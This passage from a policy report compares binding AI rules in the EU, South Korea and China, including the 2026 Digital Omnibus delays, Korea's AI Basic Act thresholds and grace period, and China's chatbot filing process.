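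The Commission has ways to check what providers report. The code brings in independent evaluators. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of turnover for a misleading answer, and it can designate a model whose provider never notified it. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, it has also opened a whistleblower tool, a complaints tool and a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models, so it can learn of problems from people other than the provider. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. The Scientific Panel has 60 experts. Relying on companies' own data is also normal in regulation. For example, drug makers run the trials that regulators use to judge their medicines.

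But a drug regulator examines those trials before anyone may sell the medicine, while the AI Office usually looks at a model after its release. Most of the Commission's checks also start from the provider's own documents or from evaluators the provider chose. The clearest exception is Article 92, which lets the AI Office test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. Virkkunen conceded in October that the most advanced models are becoming harder to assess, and that good evaluation takes talent, expertise and enough time. Until the Commission uses Article 92, the objection accurately describes how the regime has worked so far, though the law allows stronger checks.

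## What the EU delayed in 2026 and what it kept

The EU amended the AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. It postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which are AI products that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, such as software that screens job applicants or a safety component in a lift. The Omnibus is a hard test of whether the EU kept its safety rules, because legislators could have cut any part of the Act.

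### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) describes the changes to the Act as narrowly scoped. The largest was a delay to the high-risk duties, which include requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness, and were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most uses. The Commission wanted them to start only after it had confirmed that technical standards or other aids were ready. Stand-alone uses such as recruitment would then have six months, and AI built into products such as toys would have twelve. If neither standards nor other aids were ever ready, the duties would start in December 2027 and August 2028 respectively.

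According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, the Commission made no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. That is hard to reconcile with its estimate that they would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of the saving, €222.75 million, would come from dropping companies' duty to make sure their staff understand the AI they use ("AI literacy"). The delay would account for between €68 million and €204 million.

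The Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote, accepted the delay but set fixed dates, the latest the Commission's proposal allowed. They kept the AI literacy duty in weaker form. They also restored, in simpler form, the duty to register a system that its provider considers low-risk despite its use in a high-risk area. They added a ban, not proposed by the Commission, on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban on sexual images to the scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot.

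Parliament adopted its opening position in March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators then missed their late-April target because, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports, they disagreed about products already covered by EU safety law. They reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, so the compromise had much less support than the opening position. The Council approved it on 29 June.

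### What changed, part by part

| Part of the AI Act | Old date | New date | Change in substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems, stand-alone uses (jobs, credit, education, policing) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Core duties stay; simpler paperwork for smaller firms |
| High-risk systems in products (medical devices, toys, lifts) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Machinery moves to its own law; narrower definition of a safety component |
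| Marking of synthetic content | 2 August 2026 | Same for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market | None |
| General-purpose model duties | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Same | None |
| Ban on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material | No such ban | 2 December 2026 | New |
| AI Office's powers over AI systems | 2 August 2026 | Same | More systems to supervise; inspections and periodic penalties |
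| AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025 | Same | Companies must support it, no longer ensure it |

The duties on general-purpose AI models matter most for frontier safety. None of the Omnibus's 43 numbered amendments to the Act changes those duties, in Articles 51 to 55, or the fines in Article 101. The closest change is that the Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by a formal legal act, and instead publishes its assessment of whether the code is adequate. According to the preamble on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, providers can still rely on a code judged adequate.

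The AI Office gained powers and is now the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as chatbots, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep some cases, including systems provided by police forces, border agencies and banks. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy and seal records, and impose daily penalties for non-compliance. The Commission estimated in its proposal that the new tasks would take 53 full-time staff (reproduced in Riigikantselei, *Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett*, 2025, a file from Estonia's Government Office). The final law promises the office "adequate resources" without giving a number.

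The high-risk delay will have effects after it ends, because a system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. The preamble applies this exemption by type and model, so it also covers later copies of the same model. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore go on selling it unchanged for years. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the Omnibus set the cut-off for stand-alone uses 16 months later, so systems launched in that period are exempt too. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies against relying on an early launch, since a later redesign would bring the system under the rules.

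Beyond the delay, most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028. Until it does, nobody can check whether the protection is equal to the Act's. For other regulated products, the Commission must decide by August 2027 which of the Act's duties to limit because product law already covers them.

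The EU rolled back almost nothing already in force, but it did weaken the AI literacy duty, which had applied since February 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unsigned online guide, is therefore slightly wrong that nothing in force was rolled back.

The new ban covers more than "nudification" apps. A provider of an ordinary image generator breaks it if users can predictably and repeatedly make such images without much technical effort, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A company that uses the system breaks the ban only if its purpose is to make such images. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum percentage for general-purpose models. On the ban's first day, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they do about nudification apps on their services, The Brussels Times reports, but it did so under the Digital Services Act, the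 EU's law on online platforms. The ban meets the test for an added safety rule because it aims to prevent serious harm from what a system can do, although it is close to being a content rule.

### Where the pressure came from

Harmonised standards translate legal phrases such as "appropriate accuracy" into something a company can test, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they were late. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) gives this delay as a main reason for the change, as did the Commission's proposal. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also late. They were due in February 2026, and according to Legal 500 the Commission still had not adopted the final version on 20 November.

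Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the AI Act. In Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), Hanane Taidi, head of the trade association of testing companies, said many had missed that deadline. Without these authorities, she explained, no one can officially recognise the bodies that must assess some high-risk products. Her members earn money from such assessments, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem to win a delay.

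The evidence for these two causes is strong. Together they explain why a delay was necessary, but not the machinery exemption or the weaker literacy duty, which are unrelated to late standards.

On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked in an open letter for a two-year pause on the duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. A Commission spokesperson replied the next day that there would be no pause. Four months later the Commission proposed a pause for high-risk systems only, after what Slaughter and May's *AI Act changes* calls "intense lobbying".

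Companies kept lobbying while the bill was in Parliament, with mixed success. Niestadt reports that CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, wanted fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The law uses those dates, but the Commission had already proposed them as outer limits. CCIA Europe also wanted a year to adapt existing systems to the marking rules. The Commission had proposed six months, and legislators cut that to four. Telecoms companies asked, unsuccessfully, for the high-risk duties to wait until a year after the standards were ready. In March 2026, business organisations asked the EU to leave AI in regulated products to sector laws, but only machinery makers got that in full. Small firms that answered the Commission's call for evidence mostly wanted guidance and support tools, not changes to the law.

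US President Trump signed a memorandum on 21 February 2025 threatening tariffs on countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations burden American companies. In a joint trade statement that August, the EU and the US promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and a few days later Trump threatened further tariffs over digital taxes and platform laws. On 24 November, five days after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to softer EU digital rules. These threats mostly concerned digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms and dominant technology companies. The best-documented American objection to the AI Act itself concerned the code of practice, which the Commission approved anyway.

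There is some evidence of a more direct link. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Brussels had been discussing adjustments to the AI Act with the Trump administration. The Omnibus's preamble does not mention Washington, but that is weak evidence against a link, because legislators would be unlikely to give a foreign tariff threat as their reason.

The timing suggests that the Omnibus originated in Europe. The Council of the EU's press release on the final vote, *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the simplification campaign to reports by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, two former Italian prime ministers, and to a call by EU leaders in October 2024. Draghi published his report two months before the US election. The choice of what to delay is also hard to explain mainly by American pressure. Most of the largest model developers are American, and they got no relief from their model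 duties and more supervision of their chatbots. The delayed high-risk duties apply to a much wider group that includes many European manufacturers, banks and employers. But American companies sell high-risk systems too, and CCIA Europe welcomed the delay. US pressure may have strengthened the case for an Omnibus that the Commission already wanted, but no public document shows that it changed any of the dates.

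### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission had also listed the proposed AI Liability Directive for withdrawal in its work programme of 11 February 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement. The directive, which it proposed in 2022, would have helped people sue over harm from AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output.

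The withdrawal can't have been a response to Vance's Paris speech itself, although it looked like one because both came on the same day. The Commission had prepared the programme beforehand. The directive had been in trouble for some time because several governments thought the EU's revised product liability law of 2024, which covers software, made it unnecessary. Virkkunen said the Commission was acting for competitiveness and not under American pressure.

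The directive was never law and would have worked through private lawsuits, so its withdrawal removed no binding safety rule as this report defines the term. The withdrawal does show that the Commission was moving toward deregulation a few weeks into Trump's term.

### Retreat or deferral

Some critics describe all this as deregulation on both sides of the Atlantic. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, called the Omnibus "an unprecedented attack on digital rights", according to Niestadt. This reading explains the withdrawn directive, the weaker literacy duty, the machinery exemption and the missing impact assessment. It also explains why the delay permanently exempted systems launched before the new deadline. If the EU had only needed a few more months for standards, it could have required older systems to comply later, as the Act does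 for general-purpose models. The reading also fits the Commission's description of simplification as a way to make Europe more competitive.

The view that the EU deferred its product rules but kept its frontier duties explains the record better than the view that it followed Washington. A government that wanted to follow Washington would have had little reason to leave the frontier duties alone, let fines begin on schedule, give the AI Office inspectors' powers and add a ban with the Act's highest fines. Deferral also explains the fixed dates. Under the Commission's version, the start date would have depended on the Commission's own decision, up to outer limits, but the product rules now start on a known day whether or not the standards are ready.

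In a University of Turku essay, Xiaotong Sun accepts that the longer timelines may be a sensible response to bottlenecks, but warns that adaptation can become a euphemism for retreat or industry capture. Her warning applies mostly to the high-risk rules. By the five tests for divergence, the duties for general-purpose models are kept rules, which legislators reopened but left intact, and the intimate-image ban is an added one. The high-risk duties fail the tests for now because they do not yet apply, and those for machinery will have to be judged by a text the Commission has not yet written.

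If the EU postponed the high-risk duties again, the 2026 change would look much less like a deferral. Legislators can amend the fixed dates, as they did in 2026. The Commission has also begun a "fitness check" of all the EU's digital laws and collected comments on it until March 2026. It could use the results to propose further cuts before December 2027.

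## South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea let its AI Basic Act take effect as planned on 22 January 2026, before companies had clear guidance, but suspended the penalties. The EU faced the same problem and postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

The Act's full title is the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust. Most of it concerns development, including research funding, training data, data centres and help for start-ups, and a small part imposes binding duties. Kim Kyeong-man, the official in charge of AI policy at the Ministry of Science and ICT, told reporters that more than 80% of the provisions promote industry, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026).

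### From the vote to the first day

The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024 with support from both main parties. The government published it as law on 21 January 2025, the day after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The Act left many details, including the compute threshold, to an enforcement decree, which the government can issue without another Assembly vote.

The ministry planned to publish a draft decree by the end of June 2025 but took until 8 September, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), a paper for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The government had changed in June, when voters elected Lee Jae-myung president after the impeachment of Yoon Suk Yeol. The ministry then opened a revised draft to formal comment from 12 November to 22 December.

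Many companies wanted more time. In a December survey by Startup Alliance, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. At least one lawmaker proposed waiting until January 2029. On 24 December the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties and said it would finalise the decree largely as drafted (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). It promised flexible enforcement and a temporary suspension of fines instead.

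That refusal is evidence about US influence, because the new government could have asked the Assembly for a delay, as the Commission had just asked the EU's legislators. The government was willing to loosen other rules. On 27 November, according to a law-firm note on Chambers, it had published a roadmap for relaxing rules on AI training data, self-driving tests and outdoor robots, as well as the requirement to install artworks in data centres. For the Basic Act, it promised only criteria and guidelines.

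*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called the Act's safety duties for frontier AI a world first. That claim is hard to defend because the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025.

### Transparency and high-impact AI

The Act's duties cover three areas: transparency, high-impact AI and high-performance AI. The transparency duties affect the most companies. A company that offers generative AI must tell users in advance that its product uses AI and must mark the output. Realistic images, audio and video need a noticeable label, while a cartoon can carry an invisible mark in its metadata. These duties do not apply to private users. SBS's *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥"* (2026) cites a ministry survey indicating that the Act covers about 1,800 of the country's 2,500 AI companies.

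These duties are mostly content rules, like China's labelling measures, so they do not meet the safety test. They do take up much of companies' attention. The ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026, 212 of them about transparency (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*).

High-impact AI roughly corresponds to the EU's high-risk systems. It covers AI that could seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights when a company or public body uses it in an area listed in the Act, such as energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear plants, hiring, lending, transport or schooling. A company must check before launch whether its product qualifies. If it is unsure, it can ask the ministry, which normally answers within 30 days and can extend that once. If the product qualifies, the company must manage its risks, explain the main criteria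 behind its results, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records. It must also try to assess the product's effect on basic rights, which the law firm Cooley describes only as a duty to "make efforts".

There is disagreement over how much human involvement takes a system out of this category. Kim said in January that only fully automated systems count, so software that recommends job applicants falls outside if a person makes the final choice. Under that interpretation, almost no systems qualify. The government knew of no domestic service that did, and named self-driving vehicles of level 4 or above, which don't need a human ready to take over, as a possible future case.

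The Korean lawyer 이근우 takes a stricter view in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), a column on the ministry's guidelines. He writes that, under the guidelines, it matters how far a person really intervenes and how severe and frequent the harm could be. If a program scores and ranks 500 job applicants, but a recruiter reads the files and often departs from the ranking, the program probably only assists. If the recruiter approves the top ten each time, the program has in effect rejected the other 490, and the recruiter's signature would be a poor defence. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and it is unclear whether the ministry would apply this reading or the one Kim gave reporters.

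Despite uncertainty about what counts as high-impact AI, only about ten companies had formally asked the ministry by September to confirm whether their AI qualified, according to Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (2026). 김 (2026) reports in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* that a lawyer at a November event in Seoul still complained that nobody could tell which company in the chain owed which duty.

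### Article 32's three conditions

The safety rule for frontier AI is Article 32, on "high-performance" systems. The legislature adopted it with the possibility in mind that very advanced AI could escape human control, according to 경향신문's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’*. The company responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science minister. ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026) gives the three conditions in the decree, all of which a system must meet:

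- **Compute:** training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP in total.
- **Technology:** the system uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
- **Impact:** the system could have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or basic rights.

The compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the EU's. Some accounts, including Lee's paper and an English version of the ministry's own press release, wrongly give it as operations per second. That release, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, justifies the threshold by citing advances in AI and the American standard of 10²⁶, which the U.S. federal government had already dropped. It also mentions California's new law.

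Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, reaches 38% of the threshold. The EU presumes that it carries systemic risk, while in Korea it falls outside Article 32 at the first step. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, trained on the same 15.6 trillion tokens, would just miss too:

6 × 1 trillion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

With 20 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶, and the developer would have to consider the other two conditions, neither of which has a numerical threshold. A new flagship model presumably meets the second condition, the use of state-of-the-art technology, but might not three years later, so this condition avoids one weakness of a fixed compute threshold. A general chatbot with millions of users that can find security holes in software would probably meet the impact condition, while a weather model of the same size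 probably would not.

A model must meet all the conditions, so the technology and impact tests can exclude models that pass the compute test but cannot add any that fail it. A very capable model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is excluded however dangerous it is. In the EU, the Commission could designate such a model as carrying systemic risk.

### No model in scope so far

Nobody has publicly identified a model that Article 32 covers. At the January briefing, Kim said no AI in Korea or abroad met the criteria and described the rule as a precaution against far more powerful future systems.

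This is hard to believe if it refers only to compute. A hundred thousand modern chips at full speed would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about twelve days, and the largest American developers have clusters of that size. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from public information, has put xAI's Grok 3 of early 2025 well above the threshold. Kim's statement makes more sense as a judgement on all three conditions together. The ministry must then think that today's largest models either are not state of the art, which is implausible, or do not yet pose a broad and serious enough risk. It has not publicly explained that judgement for individual models.

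Events since then have made the judgement harder to defend. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and plan break-ins at an expert level. The US government restricted its export and later partly lifted the restriction. In July President Lee Jae-myung told his ministers to assume Korea would lose access to it and prepare accordingly (서, 2026, *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"⋯배경훈 "GPU 지원 있으면 미토스급 모델 개발*). A model this important to national security would seem to meet the impact condition, at least if Koreans can use it. Outsiders can't tell whether it meets the compute condition, because Anthropic does not publish the figure.

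Korean developers are unlikely to meet the compute condition soon. At the July meeting the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the state was giving each company in its national model programme 753 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and that about 10,000 would allow Korea to match Mythos. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, 753 chips would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and 10,000 would need just under four months. The B200 is perhaps two or three times faster than that, but 753 of them would still need well over a year at full speed. Article 32 will probably bind a Korean company only if the government's industrial policy succeeds.

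### Fines, orders and the grace period

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Cooley lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users that a product uses AI, failing to appoint a representative in Korea, and disobeying a corrective order or refusing an inspection. A breach of Article 32 is not among them, so the ministry would first have to investigate the company and order it to correct the breach, and could fine it only if it ignored the order.

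The fine matters little to a large developer. Foreign companies without a Korean office need a representative if, among other criteria, their total revenue in the previous year reached 1 trillion won. For a company with exactly that revenue, the maximum fine is 0.003% of annual revenue, or about 15 minutes' worth. The Act's strongest power is an order to suspend a service, which would cost a company far more. Cooley reports that the ministry can issue one if the service threatens safety.

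The grace period began with the Act and lasts at least a year. What remains of each power during that time is not entirely clear:

| Power | During the grace period |
|---|---|
| Fines | Only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations |
| Fact-finding investigations | Same exception |
| Corrective and suspension orders | Still in the Act; in practice probably limited to the same cases |
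| Advice through the help desk | Main activity |

The entry on orders is partly an inference. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, mentions only investigations and fines as deferred, which would leave the ministry able to issue orders. Jie reports more broadly that the ministry will not impose "administrative sanctions", which could include orders. Either way, the ministry would struggle to justify an order without first investigating. Article 32 therefore passes the punishment test on paper, because the ministry could act after a disaster, but until then nobody is checking whether companies comply.

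Ordinary investigations and fines can begin on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. Officials said at the outset that they might extend the grace period depending on international standards and market conditions. By mid-November 2026 they had announced neither an extension nor a timetable for enforcement. Seoul Shinmun reports that the ministry aims to revise its guidelines on high-impact AI by January 2027, or by the middle of the year at the latest. If the revision takes until mid-2027, companies will have a good argument for an extension, at least for the high-impact duties. Lee recommends a phased start with higher penalties instead.

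### "All roar, no bite"

Min, a privacy lawyer in Seoul, made the best-known case against the Act in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece on the September 2025 draft decree. He argues that the ministry weakened the law by suspending fines that were already tiny. It also kept the law's scope narrow, he says, by setting the threshold at 10²⁶, adding no new areas to the high-impact list, and excusing companies from separate measures if the developer of their AI had already complied. He concludes that meaningful oversight will have to come from the country's data protection law, whose regulator has real powers.

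Most of Min's argument has held up. A year after his article, there are no known fines under the Act, and no model is known to fall under Article 32. Min overstated the grace period by calling it "multi-year", since the ministry has committed only to a minimum of one year, though it could extend this. He also gives too little weight to the power to suspend a service. His most damaging evidence comes from the ministry's own documents, which describe the aim of the grace period as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

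This makes the December 2025 refusal to suspend the duties look less firm, but companies still have obligations during the grace period that they would not have under a moratorium. A company must already assess its product, and the ministry can investigate and fine it if the product kills someone. The ministry can also end the grace period without asking the Assembly, since the grace period rests on the ministry's own decision.

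The ministry does not really dispute that the law is light. It calls its approach "minimum regulation" and says it wrote the high-impact and high-performance rules for future risks. Kim said the Assembly passed the Act "because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going", not because it was perfect. That is a reasonable defence of a first law if the government later adds to it, but so far the government has mainly added guidance.

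Civil society groups want more than stronger penalties. Kim Ha-na, who chairs the digital information committee of Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers, says the Act gives no rights to people affected by AI and, unlike the EU's AI Act, bans no uses. Lee gives the example of Grok, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photos into sexual images. The Basic Act would have required only a watermark on those images, while other Korean laws deal with the people who make and spread them.

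### American objections

In October 2025, CCIA, the American technology industry association whose European arm lobbied on the Omnibus, told the ministry that it had serious concerns about the draft decree (CCIA, 2025). It argued that the term "AI business operator" was too broad and that the decree should separate the duties of AI developers from those of companies that build AI into their services. It also wanted "user" to mean only the final recipient of the product, and it objected to the transparency duties, the scope of high-impact AI and the impact assessments.

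The ministry made no major changes to the decree afterwards, but it loosened some details. Its final guidelines allow more flexible labels for AI content that stays inside a service, such as a game. The final decree also dropped a rule that would have required a foreign company to appoint a representative after the ministry requested data from it about an incident. The requirement now applies after a company is fined for disobeying an order. Korean companies had also asked for clearer and lighter rules, so these changes can't be credited to American lobbying alone.

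The documented dispute between the South Korean and US governments is about other digital rules. In a joint fact sheet of 14 November 2025, two days after the ministry opened the decree for comment, the two countries pledged that American companies would not face discrimination or unnecessary barriers from digital laws. The fact sheet mentions network usage fees (payments that Korean internet providers want from large content companies) and online platform regulation, but not the Basic Act. The International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, later described the Act to exporters as flexible and said Korea "remains attractive".

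Some American companies have come to like the arrangement. In October 2026 Frederico Costa, who leads regional AI policy for Amazon's cloud business, told a Seoul conference that Korea was right to spend the first year on guidance before enforcement (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). His praise is consistent with Min's criticism, because companies faced little risk of enforcement that year.

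### Amendments and the race for a Korean frontier model

Lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, within months of its taking effect in January (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). The bill most relevant to frontier safety, introduced on 3 August by Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that current law has no adequate system for such models or the cyber threats they pose. If passed, the bill would presumably let the government regulate dangerous models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which Article 32 does not allow.

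A bill from Kim Hyun of the ruling Democratic Party would require companies to set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do and to manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Another bill would classify AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact. Two others would ease or clarify the labelling rules, for example by exempting simple edits such as colour correction. Both main parties have proposed stricter safety rules, and according to 안, no bill would repeal Article 32.

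None of the safety bills had become law by mid-November. The amendments that succeeded were about promotion and access. One set, which took effect on 21 July, calls for public bodies to consider AI products first when buying and supports people who have difficulty using AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). Another, which the Cabinet approved on 13 October, requires state-funded projects to share their training data on a public platform from April 2027, according to Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026).

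In September Bae told Seoul Shinmun that Korea had no room to slow down and needed responsible development more than a slower pace. The government wants to depend less on American and Chinese AI, and the restrictions on Mythos had just shown how quickly Washington could cut off access. Bae's position is consistent with the Basic Act, which doesn't limit how fast a company may train larger models. But his position makes it unlikely that Korea will add a duty that would delay a Korean frontier model while he is minister.

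On 6 November the presidential committee on AI strategy adopted a common framework for AI legislation, after lawmakers introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about two and a half years. OhmyNews's *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련* (2026) reports that ministries must first consider amending the Basic Act or another existing law before proposing a new one. They must act at once when a danger to life, safety or basic rights is confirmed and the law clearly has a gap. The committee also set up a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national AI action plan.

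## China's binding AI rules

China has no general AI statute like South Korea's Basic Act or the EU's AI Act. Its government departments issue separate measures for each technology as it spreads, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a law-firm guide, calls "small-incision" legislation. These measures bind companies, and in one respect they go further than the EU and South Korean rules. A company may not offer its own chatbot to the Chinese public until the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has accepted a filing for it.

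### The measures of 2022 and 2023

Three measures were already in force when Trump took office in January 2025. The oldest, the algorithm provisions of March 2022, governs software that decides what people see online, for example in video feeds and search rankings. Providers must let users switch off personalised recommendations. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) adds that providers may not use customers' preferences and buying habits to charge them unreasonably different prices.

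The algorithm provisions also require providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC. This category, which later rules reuse, roughly covers services that could shape what many people think or move them to act together.

The deep-synthesis provisions of January 2023 cover software that generates or alters text, voices, images and video. Providers must verify users' identities, filter illegal content and label synthetic material that could mislead people. Apps that edit faces or voices must also prompt users to get consent from the person they are imitating.

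The generative AI measures took effect on 15 August 2023. The CAC and six other departments wrote them for chatbots, image generators and similar services open to the public in China. Providers must train on lawful data, protect personal information, prevent discriminatory output and handle complaints. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) reports that providers must also respect "core socialist values". The measures do not cover companies' internal tools or unreleased research.

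The government had loosened this text before it took effect. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a Stanford University discussion of Chinese AI law, notes that officials significantly revised the April 2023 draft. The draft had included fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and had no explicit exemption for research. The final version dropped the fines and added the exemption. China softened its main rule on chatbots a year and a half before the American withdrawal, and has kept all three measures since.

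The fines in these measures are small or absent partly because a department's measure ranks below a statute. Since 2021 the State Council, China's cabinet, has capped fines created by such measures at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) in most cases. The algorithm provisions allow fines up to that limit. The generative AI measures refer to the penalties in statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where no statute applies, the authorities can issue a warning or order corrections. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service, which would hurt a chatbot company far more than a 100,000-yuan fine.

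### How a public chatbot gets its filing

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou wants to launch a chatbot. If the chatbot only calls someone else's model, and that model already has a filing, the start-up registers with the local internet regulator. If the start-up has trained its own model, it needs a national filing. The method comes from TC260-003, a document of February 2024 by the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260). A recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded it in November 2025 and takes the same approach. Under the 2024 document, the start-up goes through these steps:

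1. It checks its training data. Reviewers read a random sample of at least 4,000 items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The start-up must drop any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful.
2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. It also writes 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer.
3. It tests the model on a random sample of at least 1,000 of the test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The last condition stops a company from blocking every political topic.
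4. It sends the provincial office of the CAC its assessment, its test questions, its data-labelling rules, its user agreement and its list of blocked keywords. The office can put its own questions to the model before the file goes to the national CAC.
5. Once the CAC accepts the filing, the start-up can launch. It must show the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

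The 90% threshold is an average, so a chatbot can pass despite failing badly on particular risks. If the 1,000 questions are spread evenly over the 31 risks, each risk gets about 32. A chatbot that gave unacceptable answers to every question on three of the risks, and no others, would fail about 97 questions and still pass with just over 90%. The company's score would not reveal this weakness, though the regulator's own questions might.

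By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing, and local regulators had registered another 955 applications that use a filed model, according to the latest count in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services at the end of 2025, 446 of them from that year. Filings therefore rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in 2026. The totals count services, so they do not show how many models or companies China has.

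Foreign products go through the same process. Apple's and Samsung's on-phone AI services were among seven that completed the filing in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly newsletter from the law firm 植德律师事务所. The average filing time in Beijing has fallen to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Regulators there had accepted 216 models by February and now give companies one-to-one guidance.

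### Rules that China has added since 2025

The labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before the EU's marking rules began to apply. The CAC issued them with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator. Providers must give AI-generated content a visible or audible label and put a hidden one in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for the hidden label and warn their users about AI-generated content. A provider may give a user a copy without the visible label if it first explains the user's duty to label the content and keeps a record for six months. The measures leave penalties to other laws. 植德律师事务所 lists a February 2026 crackdown on false information that accounts had spread without AI labels.

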